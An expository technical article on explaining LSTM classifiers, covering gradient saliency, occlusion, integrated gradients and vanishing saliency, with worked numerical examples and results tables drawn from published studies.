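# Gradient saliency, class models and occlusion for LSTM networks

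## What does it mean to ask which positions an LSTM used?

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads a sequence one position at a time, carrying a memory from each position to the next. A position may be a word, a DNA letter or a sensor reading. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997. Engineers have since used it for speech recognition, handwriting recognition and translation, and medical researchers have trained it to classify heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An LSTM classifier reads a whole sequence and returns a class, but not the positions that led to it. A doctor who has to act on the result will often want to know those positions.

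Three methods for finding the positions an LSTM used came from research on image networks. Gradient saliency takes the first derivative of a class's score with respect to each input value and treats inputs with large derivatives as important. Occlusion replaces part of the input with a fixed value and measures how much the score changes. A class model is an input optimised, with the network's weights frozen, to score as highly as possible for one class. Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, applied derivatives and class models to LSTMs that read DNA. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017), in *Visualizing LSTM decisions*, tried all three on heartbeats and handwritten digits. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) still uses derivatives, ranking the earlier snapshots of a changing graph by gradients carried back through a gated recurrent network, a close relative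 of the LSTM.

### One step of an LSTM

At position $t$ the network has an input vector $x_t$ and two vectors left over from the previous position, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the cell state $c_{t-1}$. From these it computes

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$

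$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \quad \text{(candidate value)}$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \quad \text{(cell state)}$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(hidden state)}$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are the weights, learned during training and shared across all positions. The function $\sigma$ squashes any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ squashes it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

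Suppose an LSTM has a single memory unit with a previous cell state of 2.0, and at the current position the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate value is 0.8. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2. If the output gate is 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(2.2), or about 0.49. The cell state is the memory, and the hidden state is the part of it that the rest of the network receives at this position.

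The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate, which was added later. When the gate is 1, the cell state is a running sum of everything written to it, so an early entry keeps its full size. If the gate stays at 0.9, an entry shrinks to about half a percent of its original size after fifty positions.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) describes the gates as units meant to control the flow of information rather than to be information themselves. That is a fair account of the design, but $x_t$ feeds all three gates as well as the candidate value. A position can therefore affect the outcome by writing something into the memory or by changing what happens to things that other positions wrote. In a film review, a word like "but" could carry almost no sentiment and still matter a great deal, because it lowers the forget gate's activation and erases the praise before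 it.

### From states to a class score

An LSTM produces $T$ hidden states over $T$ positions, and the readout turns them into the single vector that the classifier takes as input. The simplest readout, which *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) assumes, is the last hidden state $h_T$. The alternative is to pool all the states. Mean pooling averages them, as Lanchantin and colleagues do for DNA, while max pooling takes the largest value of each hidden-state entry across the sequence.

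Whatever the readout vector $r$, a linear layer turns it into one number per class, the class score $S_c = w_c \cdot r + b_c$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The probability of a class $c$ depends on the scores of all classes, so it can rise only because another class's score fell. To find what counted in favour of $c$, it is therefore better to look at its own score, $S_c$.

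The readout determines the routes by which a position can affect the class score. In a sequence of 100 positions, the third affects a last-state readout only through 97 further updates of the memory. With mean pooling, $h_3$ also enters the average directly, with a weight of 1/100. The class score is then exactly a sum, $S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_c \cdot h_t$. The term for $t$ can't be read as position $t$'s share of the score, because $h_t$ depends on every input from the first to the $t$-th.

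Many LSTM classifiers are bidirectional. A second LSTM, with its own weights, reads the sequence in reverse, and the classifier joins the outputs of both. Lanchantin and colleagues chose this form because DNA has no innate direction. Without pooling, the readout joins the forward network's state after the last word to the backward network's state after the first word. Positions near either end of the sequence are therefore close to one of these states, while positions in the middle are far from both.

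Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, found that this distance matters in practice. They trained classifiers on film reviews and then, at test time only, padded each review with random sentences from Wikipedia. The unpooled bidirectional LSTM's performance fell more when the padding was on both sides of the review than when it was all on one side. Max pooling greatly reduced the damage from padding, but mean pooling did not. Maini and colleagues suspect that giving every state equal weight lets the irrelevant states outweigh the relevant ones. Two LSTMs trained on the same reviews can thus depend on different positions solely because their readouts differ.

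### No attention weights to look up

Papers about LSTMs often speak of what the network "attends to" or "focuses on". In some networks the phrase has a literal counterpart. An attention readout, which Maini and colleagues treat as another kind of pooling, gives each hidden state a non-negative weight $\alpha_t$, makes the weights sum to 1, and passes on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. One can print the weights. (They are weights on hidden states, which blend many inputs, so even these are no clean record of positions.)

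A plain LSTM does not assign a single weight to each position. Its gates have a separate value for every memory unit at every position, which comes to more than 80,000 numbers for 128 units and a heartbeat of 216 readings. Inspecting an LSTM's internals directly has had mixed results. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found memory units in text networks that tracked recognisable things, such as whether the current character was inside quotation marks. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby plotted the weights and memory values of an LSTM trained on ECG beats and could not interpret either. A claim about what a plain LSTM attends to is therefore an inference, made by differentiating the score or by changing the input and observing how the score changes.

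### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

People who ask whether a position was important may be asking any of three questions. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if the value at that position changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the score came from that position. Removal is what the score would have been without it. These questions can have opposite answers, though people tend to conflate them in conversation.

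Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. If someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second 10,000. The two measures rank the investments in opposite orders, and both are correct.

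Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs in opposite orders. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives the example of $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point where both inputs are zero and the output is 1. The derivative is 1 with respect to $X_1$ and 0 with respect to $X_2$, yet the cosine term contributes all of the output and the sine term none. The two quantities also have different units, since sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output.

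A derivative can also be zero because the input's effect has saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond that. At $x = 2$, the derivative is zero even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The squashing functions in an LSTM flatten out similarly, so a word that has pushed a memory unit to its limit can have a tiny derivative.

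In a linear model, the effect of removing an input by setting it to zero equals that input's contribution. The two no longer match when inputs interact. Suppose a review calls a film "dreadful" twice, and the score is the larger of two inputs, one for each use of the word, both equal to 1. Removing either word changes nothing, while removing both reduces the score to zero. If the score is instead the product of the two inputs, removing either one reduces it to zero, so the two removal effects add up to twice the original score.

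A better way of dividing credit among the inputs does not remove this problem. Ancona and colleagues examined five methods that give each input a single number, and required that the numbers for any group of inputs add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. They proved that the methods meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. A shallow feedforward network they trained on film reviews was nearly linear, and all five methods agreed on it. On an LSTM trained on the same reviews, two methods that agree closely on other networks gave different results. An LSTM multiplies gates by signals at every position, so some disagreement of this kind is to be expected.

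Which of the three to ask about depends on the purpose. Ancona and colleagues think that an explanation should usually report the effect of an input's presence, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for individual effects on a prediction. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* treats sensitivity and contribution as equally valuable. For someone who wants to know which positions decided a classification, the stricter view seems right, because a derivative describes the effect of a hypothetical change. But a doctor would ask about sensitivity if an electrode were slightly noisy, and about removal if it had fallen off.

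### Words, letters and heart traces

The meaning of a small change, or of an absence, depends on the kind of sequence. Words and DNA letters are discrete. Lanchantin and colleagues encode each DNA letter as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. A derivative describes what happens as the 1 becomes 0.99, but no letter has that encoding. The only real changes are whole substitutions, such as replacing A with C, and the slope at A need not predict their effect. For words, the network receives an embedding, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers that represents the word, and readers can't interpret any single number in it. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) therefore combines the values for all the dimensions into one per word, for most methods by adding them.

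ECG voltage is continuous, so the derivative describes the effect of a small change that could actually occur. But neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so covering one may change the output very little, even within the stretch that determined the diagnosis. The input may also contain several simultaneous signals. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) work with brain scans in which each input feature is the activity of one brain region, so a useful answer identifies a region as well as a time.

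Readers can also judge a model's choice of positions more easily in text than in a heartbeat recording. Anyone can judge whether "dreadful" is a sensible word for a sentiment classifier to rely on, but hardly anyone can do the same for the 117th reading of a heartbeat. DNA is discrete, like text, but is no easier to judge than a heartbeat, except where biologists already know the motif, a short recurring pattern of letters, to which a given protein binds.

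### Three reasons why a map can look odd

Saliency and occlusion both produce a map with one value for each position or input value. When a map marks positions that make no sense, or leaves out positions a person would have chosen, the network may not have used the expected positions. It may also have used them but the method failed to mark them, or the map may be correct and the reader does not recognise what it marks.

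Two results from Ismail and colleagues distinguish a failure of the network from a failure of the saliency method. They generated sequences of random noise, 100 positions long, and put the only information about the class in a known block of positions, where they added 1 to certain features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. When the block covered roughly the first 30 positions, a plain LSTM classified 53.4% of the sequences correctly, which is close to chance for two classes. The network had not learned to use the block, so a map that leaves it blank is not a failure of the method. When the block ran from about position 30 to position 70, accuracy was 98.6%, so the network must have used it. Yet the gradient map missed the block, scoring 0.000 for overlap with the input on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The measure is harsh because it also counts the noise, and the best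 of the modified LSTMs in the comparison reached only 0.124.

With real data, it is rarely this clear which positions a network used. Lanchantin and colleagues describe a case where an LSTM predicted with high confidence that a stretch of DNA binds the protein MAFK, but the saliency map did not pick out the known MAFK motif. The network may have relied on other letters, the derivative may have missed the motif, or the letters the map did mark may form a pattern that biologists have yet to describe. Neither the map alone nor a general impression of which maps look sensible can show which explanation is right. Ancona and colleagues point out that people favour methods whose maps match their expectations, which penalises a method that faithfully reflects a network's unexpected behaviour.

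### Temporal output scores

Because an LSTM processes a sequence in order, we can also plot how its prediction changes along the sequence, which has no counterpart in an ordinary image network. Lanchantin and colleagues recorded the network's prediction from only the first letter of a DNA sequence, then from the first two letters, and so on to the end. They called these predictions the temporal output scores. Because their networks were bidirectional, they did the same with the sequence reversed. The plot shows where the prediction switches from one class to the other and how early the network reaches its final class.

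The jump at position $n$ in that plot is the effect of adding $x_n$ to what came before it, with everything after it still missing, so it is a mistake to read it as the contribution of $x_n$. In the review that says "dreadful" twice, the first occurrence moves the score and the second does not, though either alone would have been enough. When an early word only sets up a later one, as "not" does for "good", the score may barely move at "not" and then swing at "good", so the effect appears at "good" even though it needed both words.

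## What does the first derivative of the class score show?

LSTM researchers took gradient saliency from work on photographs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and wanted to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score for a given class. The score depends on all the pixels through several layers of non-linear functions, so no single weight gives a pixel's influence on it.

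### The slope at one image

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a model for which the ranking is obvious. If the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c \cdot I + b_c$, the size of each weight is the influence of its pixel. A deep network has no such weights, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates its score. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

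$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w \cdot (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the first derivative of the score with respect to one pixel value. If an entry is 0.2, raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. The approximation is good only near $I_0$, and a different image has a different $w$.

To turn $w$ into a map, Simonyan and colleagues drop the sign of each derivative, so that a pixel counts as influential whether brightening it raises or lowers the score. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and therefore three derivatives. They keep the one with the largest absolute size:

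$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column and $k$ is the colour. The whole map takes one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the class score back through the layers to the input. Training uses the same procedure to find derivatives with respect to the weights.

Simonyan and colleagues interpret the pixels with large derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and expect them to lie on the object. They tested this in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects. A colour-segmentation program took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as examples of the object and extended the region from them. With five guesses per image, the resulting boxes were wrong 46.4% of the time. The winning entry, which had trained on boxes, was wrong 29.9% of the time. The result is respectable for a network trained only on class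 labels, and it suggests that large derivatives tend to fall on objects. But the boxes also depended on the segmentation program, which was added because the saliency map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

### One number per position

For a sequence, the backward pass starts at the class score and works from the last position to the first, computing a derivative for every input value at every position. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* that most deep-learning software does this with a single call. For a heartbeat recorded from one electrode, the result is one derivative per reading, which is already a map. A 20-word sentence with 60-number embeddings gives 1,200 derivatives, and the analyst has to choose how to reduce the 60 for each word to one.

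*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists the rules that researchers have used to combine the derivatives. Some researchers add up or average the absolute values. Others take the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), as Arras and colleagues do for gradients. A third group takes the plain mean, and a fourth uses gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the corresponding entry of the embedding and adds the products.

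These rules can give the same word very different scores. Suppose a word has the embedding (−1, 1, 0) and the derivatives at that word are (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). The absolute values add up to 0.8, the norm is 0.51, the mean is 0 and gradient times input is −0.7. The norm is the fastest rate at which the score could change if the embedding moved a short distance in any direction. The mean describes how the score changes when all the entries rise together, which is rarely of interest, and positive and negative derivatives cancel in it. Gradient times input is closer to a measure of contribution than of sensitivity. It is the Taylor expansion's estimate of how much the score would fall if the whole embedding shrank to zero, so a negative value means the score is expected to rise.

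Bastings and colleagues show such a disagreement for BERT, a language network without recurrence, on a real film review. Of all the words in the review, "eastwood" had the highest importance by the norm of the gradient and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer checking whether the network relied on actors' names could have reached opposite conclusions, depending on the measure used.

With DNA, multiplying by the input has a simpler purpose, which is to keep only the derivative for the letter that is present. Each position has four derivatives, one per letter. Suppose the letter is A and the derivatives for A, C, G and T are 0.1, −0.8, 0.05 and 0.2. The rule for colour pixels would give 0.8, which comes from the derivative for C, a letter that is not at that position. Lanchantin and colleagues multiply by the one-hot code for A, (1, 0, 0, 0), which leaves 0.1 for A and zeros for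 the rest, and then take the absolute value.

The multiplication also discards the derivatives for the three letters that are absent. To first order, replacing the A with a C changes the score by −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9, so the position could be very sensitive to that mutation, although the map shows only 0.1. Even the 0.1 is partly arbitrary. Because the four numbers at a position always add up to 1, adding a constant to the network's input weights for all four letters and subtracting it from the bias leaves the score of every real DNA sequence unchanged, but it shifts the four derivatives at each position by a common amount. The network's scores on real DNA determine only the differences between the four derivatives.

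Lanchantin and colleagues found that the LSTM's saliency was spread across much of the sequence, while a convolutional network's was concentrated in short runs. They took this to mean that the LSTM uses all the letters together. They also extracted the nine consecutive letters with the highest total saliency from each sequence. For the LSTM, these matched the known motif in about 139 of 500 sequences on average, compared with 244 for the convolutional network. But the LSTM also predicted binding less accurately, so the lower count could be due to either its saliency map or what the network had learned.

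### Saturation in a five-step memory

A small example shows how saturation can distort the ranking of positions. It uses a one-unit LSTM cell state with the forget gate fixed at 0.9 and the other gates left out. The state starts at zero, and each step keeps 90% of it and adds the new input, $c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + x_t$. The input is (3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) and the class score is $\tanh(c_5)$.

The memory goes from 3 to 2.7, 2.43 and 2.187, and at the last position it becomes 0.9 × 2.187 + 0.5 = 2.468. The score is tanh(2.468) = 0.986, and the slope of tanh at that point is $1 - 0.986^2$, or about 0.028. The fifth input enters the final memory at full size, so its derivative is 0.028. The first input has been multiplied by 0.9 four times, which leaves 0.656 of it, so its derivative is 0.656 × 0.028, or 0.019.

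Setting the first input to zero leaves a final memory of 0.5 and a score of tanh(0.5) = 0.462, a fall of 0.524. Setting only the fifth input to zero leaves a memory of 1.968 and a score of 0.962, a fall of 0.024.

| Position | Input | Derivative | Gradient times input | Fall in score when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 |
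| 4 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

The first position accounts for more than half of the score, but its derivative is the smallest of the five, smaller even than those of the three empty positions.

Saturation is mostly responsible. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero, but the first input moved the memory to a part of the curve where the slope is about 35 times smaller. This shrinks all five derivatives by the same factor, so only the decay of 0.9 per step determines their order. The plain gradient would therefore rank these five positions the same way for any input. A real LSTM is less extreme because its gates change with the input.

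All the derivatives are correct. Raising the first input from 3 to 3.01 adds only about 0.0002 to the score. The error comes from extending the straight line from 3 to zero, which predicts a fall of 0.056 when the true fall is nine times as large.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in trained networks. They scaled the brightness of thirty photographs from zero to normal and ran them through Inception, an image network. For most of the photographs, the probability of the top class levelled off once brightness reached about a fifth of normal. The class scores before the softmax levelled off too, so differentiating the score instead of the probability does not avoid the problem. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those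 regions, the network's probability for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997. The gradient map had therefore highlighted regions that the network did not need for its prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues repeated the scaling on an LSTM that predicts the next word in newspaper text. For 20 passages, they multiplied the embeddings of the first ten words by numbers between 0 and 1 and recorded the probability of the word that came next. All but one of the curves started near zero, varied in between and were flat by the time the embeddings reached full size. The softmax may account for some of the flattening, since the curves show probabilities. They suspect that saturation is a by-product of successful training, and that the gradient of an important feature shrinks only after the network has learned to use the feature well.

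### "Hate" in three recurrent networks

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the derivative to sentiment classification. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences in which every word and phrase has a sentiment label, to train a simple recurrent network without gates, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, all with 60-number word embeddings. For each word, they plotted the absolute values of all 60 derivatives as a row of coloured cells, rather than reducing them to one number.

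In "I hate the movie", all three networks had large derivatives at "hate". The LSTM's map was more concentrated there than the simple network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's map was almost blank elsewhere. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", the simple network's map also highlighted words with no sentiment, but "hate" still stood out in all three maps even though seven or eight steps followed it. Li and colleagues attribute the sharper maps to the gates, which they presume filter out irrelevant words.

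The maps diverged on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting":

| Network | Accuracy, five classes | Accuracy, two classes | Part of the sentence marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% | "the plot is interesting" |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% | "I hate the movie" |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% | "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting" |

The simple network's map assigned no saliency to the first clause, yet the network classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave the network only "though the plot is interesting", it classified the clause as positive with high confidence. The negative classification must therefore have come from the first clause, which the map left blank. They conclude that this is a limitation of the method, because first derivatives only roughly approximate what each word contributes and may not be enough when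 the network is highly non-linear.

In the five-step memory, a strong early input can settle the outcome and have almost no slope left, while weaker later inputs have more. The same may have happened here, but Li and colleagues did not check for saturation, so this is a guess. They also considered whether the gradient had vanished on its way back to the early words, but doubted it because the network had clearly used the first clause. However, the correct answer shows only that information travelled forward from "hate" to the score, and the derivative at "hate" can still be tiny.

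This failure also weakens the conclusions Li and colleagues draw from the shorter sentences. If the simple network's map can be blank over the words that decided the outcome, the bidirectional LSTM's map might be too. They show only three sentences, all built around an obvious sentiment word, and they tested a clause separately only for the simple network.

There is an ambiguity in what they plotted, too. Their formula differentiates the class score, but they describe the values in the figures as derivatives of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The usual loss for a softmax classifier is $-\log P_c$, whose derivative is

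$$\frac{\partial(-\log P_c)}{\partial x} = \sum_k P_k\left(\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right)$$

With two classes, this derivative is the slope of the gap between the two scores, multiplied by the probability of the other class. Its values are therefore small everywhere when the network is confident. Readers can still compare words within such a map, but a fainter map does not necessarily mean that the network is less sensitive to its input.

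Li and colleagues also made maps for an LSTM network trained on 4 million English sentences to read a sentence and reproduce it. When the network was about to write "hate", the derivatives were largest around "hate" in the input, and the same held for "movie" and "plot". Later in the output, the influence of the input sentence fell as that of the words already written grew. When the network wrote "boring", the derivatives at its own earlier words "plot" and "is" were larger than those at "boring" in the input. The network may have been predicting the word from context, as a language model would, but a saturated derivative at the input word could also produce this result.

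### What averaging the gradients repairs

Two well-known remedies average the gradient over many inputs instead of using the gradient at one. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to copies of the input, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the method is meant to deal with saturation and with derivatives that change sharply between nearly identical inputs.

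Averaging over noisy copies should help with the jumps, but it has a limited effect on saturation, as the five-step memory shows. Some copies fall on a steeper part of the tanh curve, so the averaged derivatives are larger than before. However, the derivative at position 1 is exactly 0.656 times the derivative at position 5 in every copy, so the averages have the same ratio and position 1 still ranks last.

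Smoothing also introduces noise into the saliency map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that some noisy copies contain values outside the valid range, such as pixels brighter than white, and that the gradients at these invalid inputs enter the average. In one experiment the share of such noise was as high as 12.6%. The problem is worse for one-hot DNA, because every noisy copy is invalid. *SmoothGrad*'s evidence for smoothing is that the maps become more visually coherent, but a coherent map may be no more faithful than a speckled one.

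Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, address saturation directly. One chooses a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or zero embeddings, and moves in a straight line from it to the actual input $x$. The attribution for input value $i$ is its distance from the baseline multiplied by its average derivative along the way:

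$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ because summing the slopes along a path gives the total rise. This property is called completeness. In practice, one averages 20 to 300 gradients, according to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

For the five-step memory with a baseline of zeros, the slope of tanh averages 0.986 / 2.468, or 0.40, along the path, compared with 0.028 at its end. Position 1 gets 3 × 0.656 × 0.40 = 0.79 and position 5 gets 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, which together make up the whole score. In this example, multiplying the gradient by the input already corrects the order by putting position 1 first, but the two values add up to only 0.07, and averaging along the path corrects their size.

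Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar difference in their newspaper LSTM. After "the shareholders claimed more", it gave the word "than" a probability of 0.531:

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.181 | −0.136 | 0.189 | 0.661 |
| Gradients | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

Integrated gradients assign credit to "more", as an English speaker would expect, while the plain gradient there is slightly negative. In the other example, the LSTM had to predict the second "ual" (an airline company) in a sentence. Integrated gradients were largest at the first "ual", whereas the plain gradient was larger at "after". This is weak evidence, because there are only two examples and they are judged by whether the attributions make sense. Completeness guarantees only the sum of the attributions, not that it is divided correctly between words.

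The split depends heavily on the baseline. If the five-step memory belonged to a sensor that usually read 1, a baseline of 1 at every position might seem natural. The score at that baseline is already 0.999, and position 1 gets 0.011 instead of 0.79. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline whose score is near zero, which would exclude a baseline of 1, but a sensor may have no ordinary reading that gives a score near zero. For text, Bastings and colleagues list several candidates, including zero vectors, the average embedding and the embeddings of special "unknown" or "mask" tokens, and the choice can change how well the method performs.

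Interactions between inputs also remain a problem. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Another method averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, and gives each a half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". It also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples. They prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions, so the case for the method now depends on whether one accepts those.

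A theoretical fault does not always spoil the ranking in practice, either. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial words that determined the class of a text, then checked which methods found them. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) reports that the norm of the plain gradient was the most faithful method for BERT, and adopted it for that reason.

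## Does the gradient fade before it reaches early positions?

The five-step memory multiplied the derivative by 0.9 at every step back, which left the first input with 66% of the last input's derivative. Over 100 steps, the same factor would leave 0.003%. Vanishing saliency is gradient saliency that shrinks towards early positions because each step of the backward pass reduces the derivative. Li and colleagues' sentences are too short to test for it, because seven or eight steps at 0.9 still leave more than 40% of the derivative. "Hate" could therefore stand out in their maps even if the gradient faded at this rate.

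### The derivative over many steps

With a last-state readout, an input $x_t$ can affect the class score only through what the LSTM passes on from position $t$. That is a pair of vectors, the cell state $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$, and the chain rule has to follow both. If $s_k$ stands for the pair $(c_k, h_k)$, then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial s_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial s_{k-1}}$$

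Each matrix $J_k$ records how the pair at position $k$ responds to a small change in the pair before it. It has four blocks:

$$J_k = \begin{pmatrix} F_k & K_k \\ D_k F_k & D_k K_k + L_k \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives the response of the cell state, and the bottom row gives the response of the hidden state. $F_k$ has the forget gates on its diagonal. $D_k$ has the values $o_k(1-\tanh^2 c_k)$, which convert a change in the cell state into a change in the hidden state. $K_k$ and $L_k$ contain the weight matrices $U$, through which the previous hidden state affects the gates and the candidate value.

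Multiplying out the chain gives a sum over all the routes a change can take. On the most direct one, the change enters the memory at position $t$, stays there, and comes out at the end. For a single memory unit with readout weight $w$, this route contributes

$$w \; o_T(1-\tanh^2 c_T)\; \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\; \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Only the product of the forget gates gains terms with distance. Over 100 steps, a gate of 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the derivative and a gate of 0.99 leaves about 0.37. A gate with zero input has a value of 0.5, which leaves about $10^{-30}$. A gate stays at 0.99 only if its input stays near 4.6.

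Each memory unit has its own forget gates, so the derivative rarely fades at the same rate in every unit. A few units with gates near 1 can supply nearly all of the derivative at early positions. The other routes leave the memory, pass through the hidden state and re-enter through the $U$ matrices. Depending on the weights, they can shrink the derivative, enlarge it or cancel part of it, so the product of forget gates does not limit the whole derivative.

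### An extra factor in the published derivation

Ismail and colleagues follow only the hidden state from step to step. They drop every term that contains a weight matrix, on the ground that such terms vanish if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 (which a trained matrix need not satisfy). This leaves

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t) \odot f_t$$

They conclude that the forget gate controls how much saliency remains. But their formula also applies the output-gate factor $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$ at every step, even though a change that stays in the cell state passes through an output gate only once, at the end. The error comes from adding two derivatives without converting between them: $f_t$ is taken with respect to the previous cell state, and the other term with respect to the previous hidden state. With the conversion, the output-gate factors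 of neighbouring steps cancel. Ismail (2022), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series*, corrects a different term of the expansion but keeps this factor.

The printed formula greatly overstates how much the gradient fades. Suppose the forget gate is 0.99, the output gate 0.5 and the cell state 0.5. The extra factor is then 0.39, and the printed formula multiplies the derivative by about 0.39 at each step, which leaves about $10^{-41}$ after 100 steps. Multiplying by the forget gates alone leaves 0.37. Under the printed formula, saliency would vanish even if every forget gate were 1 and the memory lost nothing.

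Their conclusion about the forget gate still holds, but the diagnosis changes. On the direct route, the product of forget gates is also the fraction of what the network wrote to memory at position $t$ that remains at the end. If low gates made the derivative fade, the memory faded too, and a blank map over the early positions is correct. A blank map counts against the method only if the network demonstrably used those positions.

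### Blocks of information in random noise

The noise sequences with known blocks, which had 100 features at each position, can partly distinguish these cases. Ismail and colleagues trained a plain LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM, LSTMs with pooled readouts, an LSTM with an attention readout, and one with a modification they call input-cell attention. Each table cell gives the accuracy, then the overlap score of the gradient map.

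| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| Max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| Mean pooling | 99.9%, 0.007 | 100%, 0.038 | 99.9%, 0.033 |
| Attention readout | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| Input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

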